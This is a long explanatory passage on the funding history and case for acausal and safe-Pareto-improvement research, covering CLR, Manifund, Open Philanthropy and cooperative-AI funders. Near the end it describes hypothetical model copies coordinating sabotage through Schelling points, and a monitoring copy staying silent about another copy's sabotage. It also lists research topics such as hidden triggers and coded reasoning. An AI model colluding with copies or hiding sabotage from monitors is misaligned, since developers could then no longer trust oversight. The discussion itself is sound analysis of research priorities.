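The records for 2023 aren't quite consistent. An older version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund page lists eight grants totaling $132,500, while the current list has five, worth around $99,000. A $35,911 grant to an anonymous student, paid in January 2024, could explain the difference in the total but not in the number of grants. The trend is the same with either set of figures.

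CLR doesn't explain the decline. A lack of money is a likely reason, given CLR's own shortfall in 2023. In 2019, by contrast, the fund's managers supported a project on wild animals that they considered outside their main priorities, partly because they had so much money available. A lack of suitable applicants or a change in CLR's interests could also be the cause. The fund favors research in CLR's priority areas, which don't currently include ECL, according to CLR's *Overview* of work on the subject.

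Write-ups of the 2022 grants were promised on the older page, but most of the later grants still have only a one-line description, so we can't tell why the managers returned to acausal interactions in 2026 or what they expected to get for £1,200.

### The Manifund grant

The clearest recent grant for acausal research came from outside the CLR Fund. In 2025 Nguyen used Manifund, a website where people publish proposals and donors choose which to support, to raise money for "Acausal research and interventions", a project with Cooper and Oesterheld. The three wanted to improve how AI systems reason about decision theory because they thought poor reasoning could be very harmful and the work was urgent.

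The project received $80,050 in five donations, almost three quarters of the CLR Fund's narrow count. According to their donation records, Thomas Larsen gave $30,000 and later another $10,000, and Lauren Mangla gave $30,000. The remaining $10,050 came from other donors.

Larsen and Mangla were giving away money that Manifund had raised. Both are regrantors, Manifund's term for people with experience in AI safety who each receive a budget of at least $100,000 and can give it away without a committee's approval. Manifund intended the system for quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to early-stage projects. One or two sympathetic regrantors are enough to fund a speculative proposal, much as a single keen evaluator can get a charity funded through SFF.

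Larsen explained his decision on the project's page. He thought the team included some of the clearest thinkers on acausal interactions, and several people he trusted had recommended the project. But he had serious doubts: he considered the subject so difficult that the team might well make no progress, and he wasn't sure that progress would do more good than harm. He gave anyway, because he trusted the team to be careful and thought few other funders would pay. He added the last $10,000 of his budget when fewer people had donated than he expected.

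Mangla left no explanation there. Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund and welcomed it as neglected philosophical work, but he had only skimmed the team's test of how well language models understand decision theory, so most of the scrutiny came from Larsen and the people he consulted. The donors also weren't independent of each other. Both now work for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded. Kokotajlo, the field's first grantee, therefore has close ties to two of its most recent donors.

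The team planned to base the funded part of the project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The money would pay for at least Cooper's salary and research expenses for Oesterheld and Nguyen, and possibly for computing, travel and retreats. A CLR researcher cost roughly $330,000 a year in 2023, so at that rate $80,050 would cover about three months of one person's work. The team set a low minimum because it was also applying elsewhere.

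In one planned experiment, the researchers would train language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma by having them play against copies of themselves, which should teach the models to act as CDT recommends. The researchers would then ask the models for their opinions on decision theory to see whether those had changed too. If so, an AI company could push its models towards CDT without meaning to. The team also wanted to write training data with good examples of reasoning about such problems, and to persuade AI companies to use its methods.

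By the time of Nguyen's progress update, the team had not spent any of the grant, for practical reasons, and its funding and organizational plans had changed repeatedly. It still planned to pay Cooper with the money. Nguyen said that having the money secured had still helped with budgeting and made the team more willing to move together to the San Francisco Bay Area. Until then, Cooper and Oesterheld had worked at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and Nguyen at the Polaris Research Institute in Berkeley.

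Most of the research in the update aimed to measure and improve how language models reason about questions with no agreed answer, such as those in philosophy. The team had built a dataset for this, which Nguyen said had attracted interest from the AI company Anthropic, and was developing a model that could write good critiques of arguments. This work was less about acausal questions than the project's title suggests, but the team expects to do much of its future work with AI assistants and wants them to be good at philosophy. The same tools would help with many other subjects. The team had also drafted 10 to 15 blog posts to introduce the field of acausal research.

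The team had not yet used the grant, so other money must have paid for the work in the update. The grant gave the team security when it didn't know who would employ it, and this may have mattered more than the extra research $80,050 could fund. Nguyen also expected to learn within about five months whether the team would need a lot more support or none, which suggests that a funding decision much larger than the Manifund grant was pending.

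About five months after the update, Nguyen withdrew the full $80,050 and filed a final report on the project's results and spending. The withdrawal was a single payment, so the transaction record can't show how much went to Cooper's salary, which was still the intended use of the money at the time of the update.

### Other funds

The Long-Term Future Fund supports many individual researchers on unusual topics, so it is the most obvious other place to look for such grants. Its May 2021 report lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795 in total, and none of their descriptions mentions acausal interactions or bargaining.

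Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's other grants went to related work. Its *November 2020* (2020) lists $100,000 for Kosoy to develop a mathematical theory of AI and its alignment. The CLR Fund later paid two people to work on her infra-Bayesianism, so the two funds had some interests in common. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists $30,000 for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to study self-reference, which matters for agents that reason about themselves and each other. Neither grant description mentions acausal interactions, so these grants don't belong in the narrow count.

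The published lists are also incomplete. In May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund made anonymous grants and referred two more, worth $120,000, to private donors. It said it could do the same for applicants who would find public reporting difficult. It later made public reporting optional for everyone it funded, according to the *July 2021* report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. Given CLR's worries about publicity, people who study acausal threats may be especially likely to want privacy.

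The same report records $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF. If the Long-Term Future Fund did support acausal research privately, Tallinn may have paid for part of it without choosing the project.

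## The case for paying for this research

Supporters of acausal research have argued that extreme suffering is very bad, that a lot of value is at stake, that few researchers work on the problem, and that the same work is useful in ordinary conflicts. Donors don't need to share a worldview, because someone could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others. But the reasons don't all favor the same projects, so it matters which ones a donor accepts.

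### Preventing the worst outcomes

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) mainly wants to reduce involuntary suffering, including that of animals and any future artificial minds. According to its *About us* page, CLR believes that even large amounts of happiness can't easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering.

Giving suffering more weight than happiness can greatly change a donor's priorities. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with as much suffering as a good future would have happiness. A donor who weighs the two equally would value removing that risk at 1% of the value of a good future, while a donor who thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering would value it as much as a whole good future.

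Extending this argument to acausal research requires three more premises: that threats between powerful agents could cause much of the worst suffering, that some of those threats would be acausal, and that research could make them less likely or less harmful.

Donors can also reach the same priority without giving suffering extra weight. In its appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that donors might doubt the future will be good enough on average to make preventing extinction the top priority. They might also think that AI safety researchers have neglected s-risks.

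A doubter can reject the weight given to suffering, or accept it and fund other work to reduce s-risks. For example, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), another s-risk charity, sought $200,000 for 2026 to pay for research, a fellowship and outreach. The full amount would support the equivalent of three full-time staff. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) doesn't mention acausal interactions.

### How much could be at stake

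People who don't give suffering special weight may care more about the claims in the Manifund proposal. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld argue that if humanity builds aligned AI, handling acausal interactions badly could lose all of humanity's resources, while handling them well could multiply the value humanity creates. If the AI is unaligned, its cooperation could still benefit distant civilizations that partly share our values. The research might therefore be useful even if efforts to align AI fail.

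The team worries that AI systems will follow causal decision theory (CDT) or be bad at decision theory in general. Other agents could then exploit them through "acausal money pumps", which are series of deals that each look acceptable to the victim but together leave it worse off. Handling these interactions well could instead bring gains from trade, as in the earlier example of two universes with the wrong resources.

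Most of the universe probably lies beyond our causal reach, so the stakes could be much larger than anything on Earth. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), notes that a traveler leaving Earth at the speed of light would never reach most of the universe. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* bases the argument for ECL on the likely size of the universe and the view that one should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

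Many doubters reject the decision theory. Supporters have a better reply than Newcomb's problem, in the form of a bet devised by Arif Ahmed, the philosopher whose teaching the CLR Fund bought out. Sylvester Kollin describes it in *ECL potential objections and FAQ*. An agent must choose one of two bets on a proposition about the past, namely that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2:

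| | Proposition is true | Proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Ahmed argues that CDT recommends Bet 1, because the agent can't change the past and Bet 1 pays $9 more whether the proposition is true or false. But if the past determines our choices, anyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

One reader of the FAQ objected that a follower of CDT could take Bet 2, because choosing it makes the proposition true. This objection seems to give up the ordinary idea that causes come before their effects. Kollin acknowledges that philosophers also dispute whether the bet is a genuine decision problem, and the FAQ says that CDT has a lot of academic support. The bet is a good reason not to be certain of CDT, but it doesn't show that distant strangers' choices depend on ours in any useful way.

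ECL recommends helping agents with different values only if our choices are evidence about what those agents will do, and people who reject CDT can still doubt that premise. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. If so, offering to help agents with different values gives us little evidence that they'll help in return. DiGiovanni leads CLR's research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), so this doubt comes from inside the organization.

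Lukas Finnveden, who was then at Open Philanthropy, is more optimistic but still cautious. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, he guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. He limits the argument to people whose values would give most weight to distant effects if those effects were large enough, which excludes someone who cares mainly about people nearby.

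Finnveden also shows how ECL could strengthen the case for reducing suffering. If ten times as many distant agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but their choices correlate with yours half as strongly, work against suffering would become five times as valuable. Separately, he thinks ECL could plausibly multiply the value of getting misaligned AI to treat alien civilizations better by about 1.5 to 10.

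Finnveden's multipliers are large but not astronomical. They apply only to particular kinds of work, and he isn't confident in any of them. A donor could accept them and still put most of her money elsewhere. CLR, by contrast, told donors that acausal effects could dwarf causal ones, which would seem to make almost any other use of money trivial.

### A small field

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has long argued that its work is neglected, and its claim has become more specific. In *Fundraiser 2020* (2020), it called itself one of the few organizations that share its priorities. In its appeal for 2023, it said it was among the few that do or support work on acausal interactions. The team on Manifund knew of nobody else working even close to full-time on the problem it wanted to solve.

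Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) also get little attention. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program* puts the 2026 workforce at the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time people. Forethought, a research organization, points out that several institutions that worked on related big-picture questions have closed, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

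Neglect matters because the first people in a field can often make the easiest discoveries. Suppose each doubling of a field's workforce produces the same amount of progress. Adding one researcher to a field of 2.5 would then produce about 84 times as much progress as adding one to a field of 250.

That comparison only works if the two fields are equally important and equally easy to make progress in. A field can also be small because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. So neglect can make research more valuable only if the research is already worthwhile for other reasons.

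The field may lack skilled people more than it lacks money. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk attributed slow progress on SPIs to its "very limited capacity" and responded with a four-week online course to find and train people. If few people can do the work, donations may have to fund training before research.

### Use in ordinary conflict

Some of this research could be useful even if acausal interactions never happen. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over a resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. If both do this before either can check what the other has done, their demands will total 120% of the resource, and they may fight over it.

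A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) could limit the damage when two AI systems fail to reach a deal. The systems could agree in advance to bargain exactly as they otherwise would but, if bargaining fails, to accept the outcome of a simulated war in place of a real one. They wouldn't need to agree on a fair division, and neither would have to lower its demands. These systems are in causal contact, so a donor who thinks acausal extortion is nonsense could still fund this work.

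Acausal reasoning may have ordinary uses that don't require any theory about aliens. The Manifund team suggests that a language model should sometimes take into account what would happen if every copy of it gave the same advice. For example, if a chatbot recommends the same quiet beach to 100,000 people, the beach will get crowded. The model can account for this because its copies may well give similar answers.

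People who work on cooperative AI have shown some interest in SPIs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) lists a seminar Nathaniel Sauerberg gave on them that March. But Sauerberg is a former CLR fellow, and the CLR Fund had supported his work on SPIs, so the seminar is weak evidence of independent interest.

One objection to funding this research is that AI systems capable of catastrophic conflict would also be capable of finding SPIs. DiGiovanni largely agrees, and thinks they will probably use SPIs by default. But he worries that AI systems or people might rule SPIs out by accident, for example through hasty commitments. The research is therefore worth funding only if it helps enough in those cases to justify its cost.

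The overlap is also much greater for bargaining research than for ECL. CLR itself expected that ECL and concern about s-risks would probably lead to somewhat different work on cooperation. A donor who finds only this argument convincing should probably fund research on bargaining or Cooperative AI rather than ECL.

### An illustrative calculation

Most of these arguments can fit into one calculation. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that:

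- the probability that acausal interactions matter is 5%
- they put 10% of the future's value at stake
- a research project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of securing that value
- the project costs $1 million

Multiplying the first three numbers gives 0.0000005, or half a millionth of the future's value for $1 million. If the donor's best alternative would secure one millionth for the same price, the acausal project is half as good, and the donor should choose the alternative.

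| Change to the acausal project | Gain per $1 million, in millionths of the future's value | Compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Half as good |
| One input ten times more favorable | 5 | Five times as good |
| One input ten times less favorable | 0.05 | One twentieth as good |
| Two inputs ten times more favorable | 50 | Fifty times as good |
| Two inputs ten times less favorable | 0.005 | One two-hundredth as good |

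Because the inputs are all multiplied together or, in the case of cost, divided, a tenfold error in any one of them can reverse the decision, and errors of that size are easy to make here. Someone fairly sympathetic to evidential decision theory (EDT) might put the first probability at 50%. If humanity could lose all its resources, as the Manifund team warns, the share at stake would be 100%. The chance that research succeeds is probably the hardest to estimate, since nobody has a record of similar projects to compare it with.

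The calculation also assumes that the research can only help. Thomas Larsen, who gave the project $40,000 through Manifund, wasn't sure of that. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 is the chance that the project changes the outcome at all, with a 60% chance that the change is good and a 40% chance that it's equally bad. The expected gain then falls from 0.5 to 0.1 millionths, because the harm cancels most of the benefit. If good and bad changes are equally likely, the expected gain is zero, however large the stakes are.

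The estimate depends less on acausal interactions if the research also helps with ordinary conflict. Suppose the project is about bargaining, and there is a 20% chance that ordinary conflict between AI systems puts 10% of the future's value at stake. With the same chance of success, this adds 2 millionths, for a total of 2.5 millionths. If acausal interactions are ten times less likely to matter, the total falls only to 2.05 millionths. But if AI systems would adopt the same methods without the project nine times out of ten, it falls from 2.5 to 0.25 millionths.

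A donor who cares mainly about suffering can use the same calculation with expected future suffering instead of value. How neglected the problem is affects the chance of success.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

A calculation like this can seem to justify anything. In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use otherworldly powers to help a trillion people in return. You almost certainly shouldn't believe him, but if you think the promise is too unlikely to be worth the money, he can promise to help more people. Because the universe may be infinite, a supporter of acausal research could similarly raise the stakes to offset almost any drop in the probabilities.

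The main reply is that the ideas behind ECL aren't that unlikely, according to the EA Forum's automatic summary of *ECL potential objections and FAQ*. Many people find it plausible that the universe is very large, and many would cooperate with a near-copy of themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the subject because it sounds strange, but it doesn't cover the other steps, such as whether our choices correlate with those of agents who have different values, or whether $1 million of research would change anything. The 1 in 10,000 chance used in the calculation is also small, although people who donate to prevent human extinction often accept similar or longer odds.

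A reader of the FAQ offered another defense. If many similar donors in distant worlds face the same choice, it may be almost certain that some will succeed, even if each has only a small chance. For example, if a million donors each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, about 100 of them will succeed. Someone who accepts acausal reasoning could treat her own choice as evidence of what the whole group will choose.

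But the chances might not be independent. As the same reader pointed out, AI alignment could be similarly difficult everywhere, and similar people tend to make similar mistakes. If acausal research is useless here for a general reason, it's probably useless in the other worlds too. This defense also can't persuade a follower of CDT, who doesn't count the distant donors' successes.

Large stakes cause a further problem when we don't know whether an action helps or harms. The reader's example assumes a 10% chance that acausal influence is real. If it is, the action's expected value lies between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51. If it isn't, the value is 10^20. The overall expected value lies between about −5 × 10^49 and 10^50. The ordinary benefit of 10^20 is too small to make a practical difference, and we still can't tell whether to act.

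One response is to set aside the effects we are clueless about. Kollin, Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé develop two ways to do this in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Research*. They argue that this approach favors helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future. A donor who accepted this argument might well ignore acausal effects and much of the rest of CLR's mission.

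### What supporters said about CLR

CLR published several testimonials with its appeal for 2023. Finnveden wrote that CLR's focus areas seemed to him "the most important areas for reducing future suffering", and that he had learned a lot from its research. Daniel Kokotajlo called AI cooperation and s-risk reduction a high priority "almost regardless of your values / ethical views". He considered CLR's thinking on both topics better than anyone else's, including that of Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization.

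Kokotajlo was a lead researcher at CLR until mid-2022. After moving to OpenAI, he continued to work with former colleagues and mentor CLR's summer fellows. The CLR Fund had also paid for his early acausal research. These ties meant that he knew the work very well, but also that he was partly recommending his own.

Finnveden was more independent of CLR at the time. His Open Philanthropy staff profile, *Lukas Finnveden*, says he joined in September 2022 from the Future of Humanity Institute and mentions no job at CLR. His ties to CLR's researchers are clearer in later work. He thanked several of them for comments on his ECL posts, and DiGiovanni credits him with significant input on the SPI agenda. He has also worked at Redwood Research, according to Forethought's *Why make deals with misaligned AIs*, and the Manifund team planned to base its project there.

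Neither man mentioned acausal research by name, so their praise is weak evidence that they supported funding it. CLR also chose the testimonials for a fundraiser, so it was unlikely to include critics.

In his testimonial, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said he was glad that someone was doing CLR's job and credited it with occasional small amounts of progress. He would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he saw as "obvious dead-ends", though he didn't say which projects he meant. His testimonial is probably the most useful to a donor because he supported CLR's aim while doubting some of its research.

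### The change in CLR's appeals

In its fundraising appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed acausal research as a separate reason to donate, alongside reducing s-risks, preventing AI conflict, and general research on the long-term future. It argued that if decisions have important acausal implications, understanding those implications would be a key priority.

In December 2025, Tristan Cook posted an appeal for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which was by then raising money mainly for other work. The appeal relied mostly on the danger that malicious AI could cause extreme suffering, which it gave as the reason to study AI personas, and on the usefulness of SPIs for both acausal safety and AI conflict more broadly. It did not repeat the earlier claim that acausal effects could dwarf everything else.

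CLR didn't explain the change. Cooper, its main ECL researcher, had left, and DiGiovanni had published his doubts about ECL that year. CLR may also have thought donors would find the other work easier to understand. By mid-2026 it described its research as two streams, personas and SPIs. It had also started a program for affiliates, who can pursue new agendas outside those streams. A donor who wants to fund acausal research for its own sake would now do better to look for a particular researcher or project than to give CLR general support.

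## How mainstream alignment funders have responded

A few individual donors have found the arguments for acausal research persuasive, but larger funders of AI safety research have been more cautious. Open Philanthropy supported CLR's parent organization but had concerns about how that organization communicated. Other funders pay for research on conflict between AI systems that interact directly.

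### Open Philanthropy's reservations

When Open Philanthropy gave the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) $1,000,000 in 2019, it published its reasons and doubts. It said it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but it considered EAF's work speculative and thought that careless communication about that work could be counterproductive. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work up to then, though clearly positive about some projects.

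A major purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. For example, someone who wants humanity to flourish for billions of years and someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering can both support research on how AI systems might avoid war, even though they would disagree about whether a small chance of terrible suffering outweighs a large chance of flourishing.

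These reasons have little to do with decision theory, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention acausal interactions in its explanation. The grant is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had judged acausal research favorably or unfavorably.

The grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over EAF. EAF budgeted $994,000 for 2020, so $500,000 a year would cover about half its costs. EAF had 15 months of reserves and could have survived without the money, but an organization with about seven employees has good reason to listen to a funder of that size.

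### What the communication guidelines asked

Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, also worked with EAF on guidelines for writing about the long-term future. EAF wrote a set for people who focus on suffering, and Beckstead then wrote a matching set for people who focus on preventing extinction.

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, were worried about readers who combine three beliefs:

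- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always maximize expected value by one's own lights, even against common sense and the wishes of most other people.
- One should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who holds all three beliefs might decide to help bring about human extinction. EAF already argued against the second belief. It regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism and didn't want to discourage it in general, so it asked writers to promote the first less.

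The guidelines made four requests:

- Reduce the chance that a reader will contemplate causing extinction, mainly by writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks and saying less about how bad the future could be.
- Go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against suffering-focused views.
- Promote cooperation and compromise with people who have other values.
- Use vivid descriptions of suffering only where they are essential, and put them in context.

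The requests covered everything from scholarly papers to personal blogs. EAF wanted writers to choose honesty when it conflicted with cooperation. It also said it would not tolerate serious violence in the name of reducing suffering.

A researcher could study acausal extortion and still follow all four requests. The last one would make some papers harder to write, since explaining extortion requires describing the threat. EAF also suggested circulating sensitive work privately among researchers, and in 2019 it shared nine internal articles and working papers with attendees of its workshops. Private circulation reduces the risk from careless readers, but it also prevents funders who don't receive the research from evaluating it.

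The guidelines used an acausal argument. Vollmer and colleagues listed "multiverse-wide superrationality", an earlier name for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), among the reasons to cooperate with people who have different values. They also expected practical benefits that didn't depend on ECL, including joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

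### What others promised in return

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked writers to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a future with a great deal of suffering. One of his examples of a possible cause was conflict between advanced AI systems. He also asked them to state the assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as the view that it is very valuable for many happy generations to exist.

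Beckstead's most specific request was that writers mention ways to reduce astronomical harms, which he marked as especially important to EAF. The request applied only if the writer was comfortable with the idea and thought it helpful, the audience was receptive, and the writer followed EAF's guidelines. He added that nobody should support proposals they found unpromising or make an idea sound more plausible than they thought it was.

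Open Philanthropy endorsed these guidelines, as did MIRI, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality. So did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman. Their promise to mention s-risks was valuable to a small organization, because most of the people it hoped to influence read these authors first. But it was a much smaller commitment than promising to fund work on s-risks.

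### Was the exchange fair?

When EAF told its supporters about the guidelines at the end of 2019, one reader objected that the exchange was lopsided. People who give happiness and suffering equal weight already have reason to fear a future full of suffering, so they can easily mention that risk, whereas EAF's writers had to present arguments against their own moral views.

EAF replied that the two sets of guidelines made fairly similar recommendations and that balanced arguments were more likely to convince other effective altruists. Most of the community members it had consulted approved. The reader still saw a difference between the two sides but accepted that the arrangement might be fair.

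The same reader suggested two organizations, one to work on s-risks and the other to promote suffering-focused ethics. This would suit a donor who cares about AI conflict but doesn't want to fund moral advocacy. EAF had already moved partly in that direction by deciding to do less public advocacy and more research on s-risks. EAF treated the guidelines as an experiment and planned to reassess them at the end of 2020.

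EAF admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson made a more serious accusation. He was a doctoral student at Stockholm University and had worked for CLR when it was called the Foundational Research Institute. Knutsson (2019) suspected that the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views about the future. He said he had gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also said EAF had told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them.

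Knutsson had a personal stake in the dispute. EAF's passage on risky content linked to his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which challenges moral views like Beckstead's. After a journal accepted the paper, Stefan Torges, who helped run EAF, asked him whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter.

Knutsson then asked both organizations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. He reports that a spokesman for Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the published explanation, and that Torges told him he couldn't share more information and later that EAF didn't want to discuss the issue with him. Knutsson published only summaries of their replies because neither had given him permission to quote them.

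The claim about the grant rests on one person's account of a private conversation, which isn't enough to establish that the grant had a formal condition. A looser connection between the grant and the guidelines is very likely, because EAF itself linked the guidelines to funders' interest, and Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to encourage an emphasis on shared goals, which is much of the advice in the guidelines. The guidelines may also have been worded more strongly at the time of the grant. Knutsson saw a version in July 2019, but the version he was able to keep dates from September, after he had complained.

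If the grant did come with conditions, they concerned how people write about the value of the future. The guidelines include no request to avoid decision theory. The episode therefore offers little evidence that funders are suppressing acausal research, though it might offer some that they are suppressing moral pessimism.

### Paying for conflict between AI systems that meet

Funders have been much more willing to fund research on ordinary conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which Macroscopic Ventures endowed, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in offering $10 million for research on safety among multiple AI agents. That is about ninety times what the CLR Fund has given for acausal research on the narrow count. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* also lists Google.org as a partner, with awards of up to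 $300,000 or up to $1 million and a deadline of 8 August 2026.

The funders mainly argue that making each AI model safe by itself is "insufficient" (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Suppose two companies use AI agents to trade shares. Each agent does what its owner wants, but both sell when prices fall, so each one's sales trigger more sales by the other. Together they can crash the market, even though neither agent is unsafe by itself.

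These agents share digital infrastructure, so they are in causal contact. Their dealings will also leave records, which researchers can study.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, market forces will solve some of these problems, and the fund is for those the market would leave unsolved. The same argument could be made for acausal research, perhaps even more strongly, because a company will notice if its agent keeps losing negotiations but would never notice a loss in an acausal deal. But a funder wouldn't notice either. A successful project on trading agents makes crashes rarer in simulations, while a successful project on acausal trade might produce no observable change.

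In its ordinary grant round, the Cooperative AI Foundation accepts proposals only in the areas it lists. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gives the highest priority to understanding and evaluating the capabilities and tendencies that matter for cooperation. For example, a researcher might test whether a model can make a believable promise and whether it usually keeps one. Applicants who think an important area is missing can suggest it for a later round.

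The Foresight Institute's interests come closer to CLR's bargaining research. Its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security covers the prevention of collusion and manipulation, group coordination, and "Pareto-preferred coordination agents". An outcome is Pareto-preferred if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are stricter because they are compared with the original bargaining, not with having no deal. If an agent finds two companies a deal that is better for both than no deal, but one of them would have negotiated a better deal by itself, the agent's deal isn't an SPI.

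CLR has already benefited from these priorities, since both funders paid for its experiments on spiteful AI models. Funding for a proposal about threats from other universes would be much harder to get.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 request

In 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in technical AI safety research. It said it wanted to find safety techniques for AI agents of nearly human ability, and techniques that could still work for superintelligence. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 areas in detail, starred its favorites and put a dagger beside those where it would hold proposals to a high standard. The table groups the areas by subject.

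| Subject | Favorites | No mark | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoking and preventing misbehavior | Inputs that make models break their rules; hidden triggers for bad behavior; new ways to make models obey rules in the worst case | Making models forget dangerous facts | None |
| Catching deception | Safeguards against models that attempt sabotage; models that pretend to share their developers' aims; coded reasoning and messages | Whether models can hide dangerous behavior; models that exploit human raters' mistakes | None |
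| Models' choices and reasoning | None | What guides models' choices; getting models to do more of their reasoning in plain language | None |
| Models' internal workings | Practical uses of techniques for looking inside models | Monitoring internal states; how models represent concepts; small models for study; benchmarks; estimating rare misbehavior | More transparent model designs |
| Theory | None | What kinds of models training tends to produce | Clearer thinking about the risks; new approaches to aligning superintelligence |

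None of the 21 areas is decision theory, bargaining or conflict between AI systems. But parts of three of them come close.

Open Philanthropy wanted to see more research on whether models can hide dangerous behavior, including work like an existing study of Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating because they seem obvious. For example, two copies of a model might want to sabotage their developer but succeed only if they act on the same day. They could coordinate without exchanging messages if each worked out that the other would pick the first of the month. Acausal trade requires the same kind of mutual prediction.

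Open Philanthropy listed skill at acausal reasoning as a danger. The team that raised money on Manifund for acausal research worries that AI systems will be bad at it, while a funder concerned about sabotage has reason to worry that they will be good at it. Both could be right. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's work. A copy that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and wants a reward for catching mistakes will report the other's sabotage. A copy that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) might stay silent, because its silence is evidence that the other copy would do the same for it. Open Philanthropy didn't make this argument, but the argument gives mainstream alignment funders a reason to hesitate before paying to improve models' acausal reasoning.

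The area on what guides models' choices is more promising for acausal researchers, since it covers the motivations and "decision procedures" behind a model's behavior. The Manifund team's planned Prisoner's Dilemma experiment might well have qualified. Open Philanthropy gave the area neither a star nor a dagger.

More abstract work would fit most naturally under foundational research on agency, which Open Philanthropy included under clearer thinking about the risks. Its example questions were how to identify agents, which superintelligent minds would be stable or coherent, and whether an AI's goals are distinct from its beliefs. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants with a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects and preferred projects with some connection to experiments.

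Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for setting a high bar. The topic had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from those that miss the point. Open Philanthropy also considered past work on agency extremely difficult and remote from real AI systems.

Both reasons seem to apply at least as strongly to acausal research. The second is also hard to fix because the people who understand the subject best are often the applicants' colleagues or future collaborators, as the CLR Fund's grants showed. A funder without its own experts has to rely on their judgment or not fund the research.

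Open Philanthropy was still interested in theoretical work. It called the estimation of rare misbehavior one of its favorite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. Researchers in that area try to calculate the probability of events too rare to find by random testing. They can check a method on less rare events by running the model many times and counting how often those events occur. Nobody has found a comparable check for theories of acausal trade.

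### Doubts about method

Nate Soares complained about "obvious dead-ends" in an otherwise respectful testimonial for CLR's 2023 appeal. He pointed out that nobody else was even trying to avoid what he called "fates worse than the destruction of civilization", and thought any progress was laudable.

Soares is unlikely to oppose all acausal research. In the same appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cited a 2018 work by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the arguments for considering the non-causal implications of one's actions. He could have had a particular acausal project in mind, or something unrelated. His testimonial shows that someone can accept both CLR's aim and a non-causal decision theory and still doubt that CLR's research will succeed.

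CLR also reported fruitful conversations with people at Open Philanthropy and MIRI about the work of the group whose research included ECL. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote at length about ECL, was on Open Philanthropy's staff. Some people at these organizations clearly took the subject seriously, even though it wasn't one of the areas in Open Philanthropy's request.

### Later requests and missing refusals

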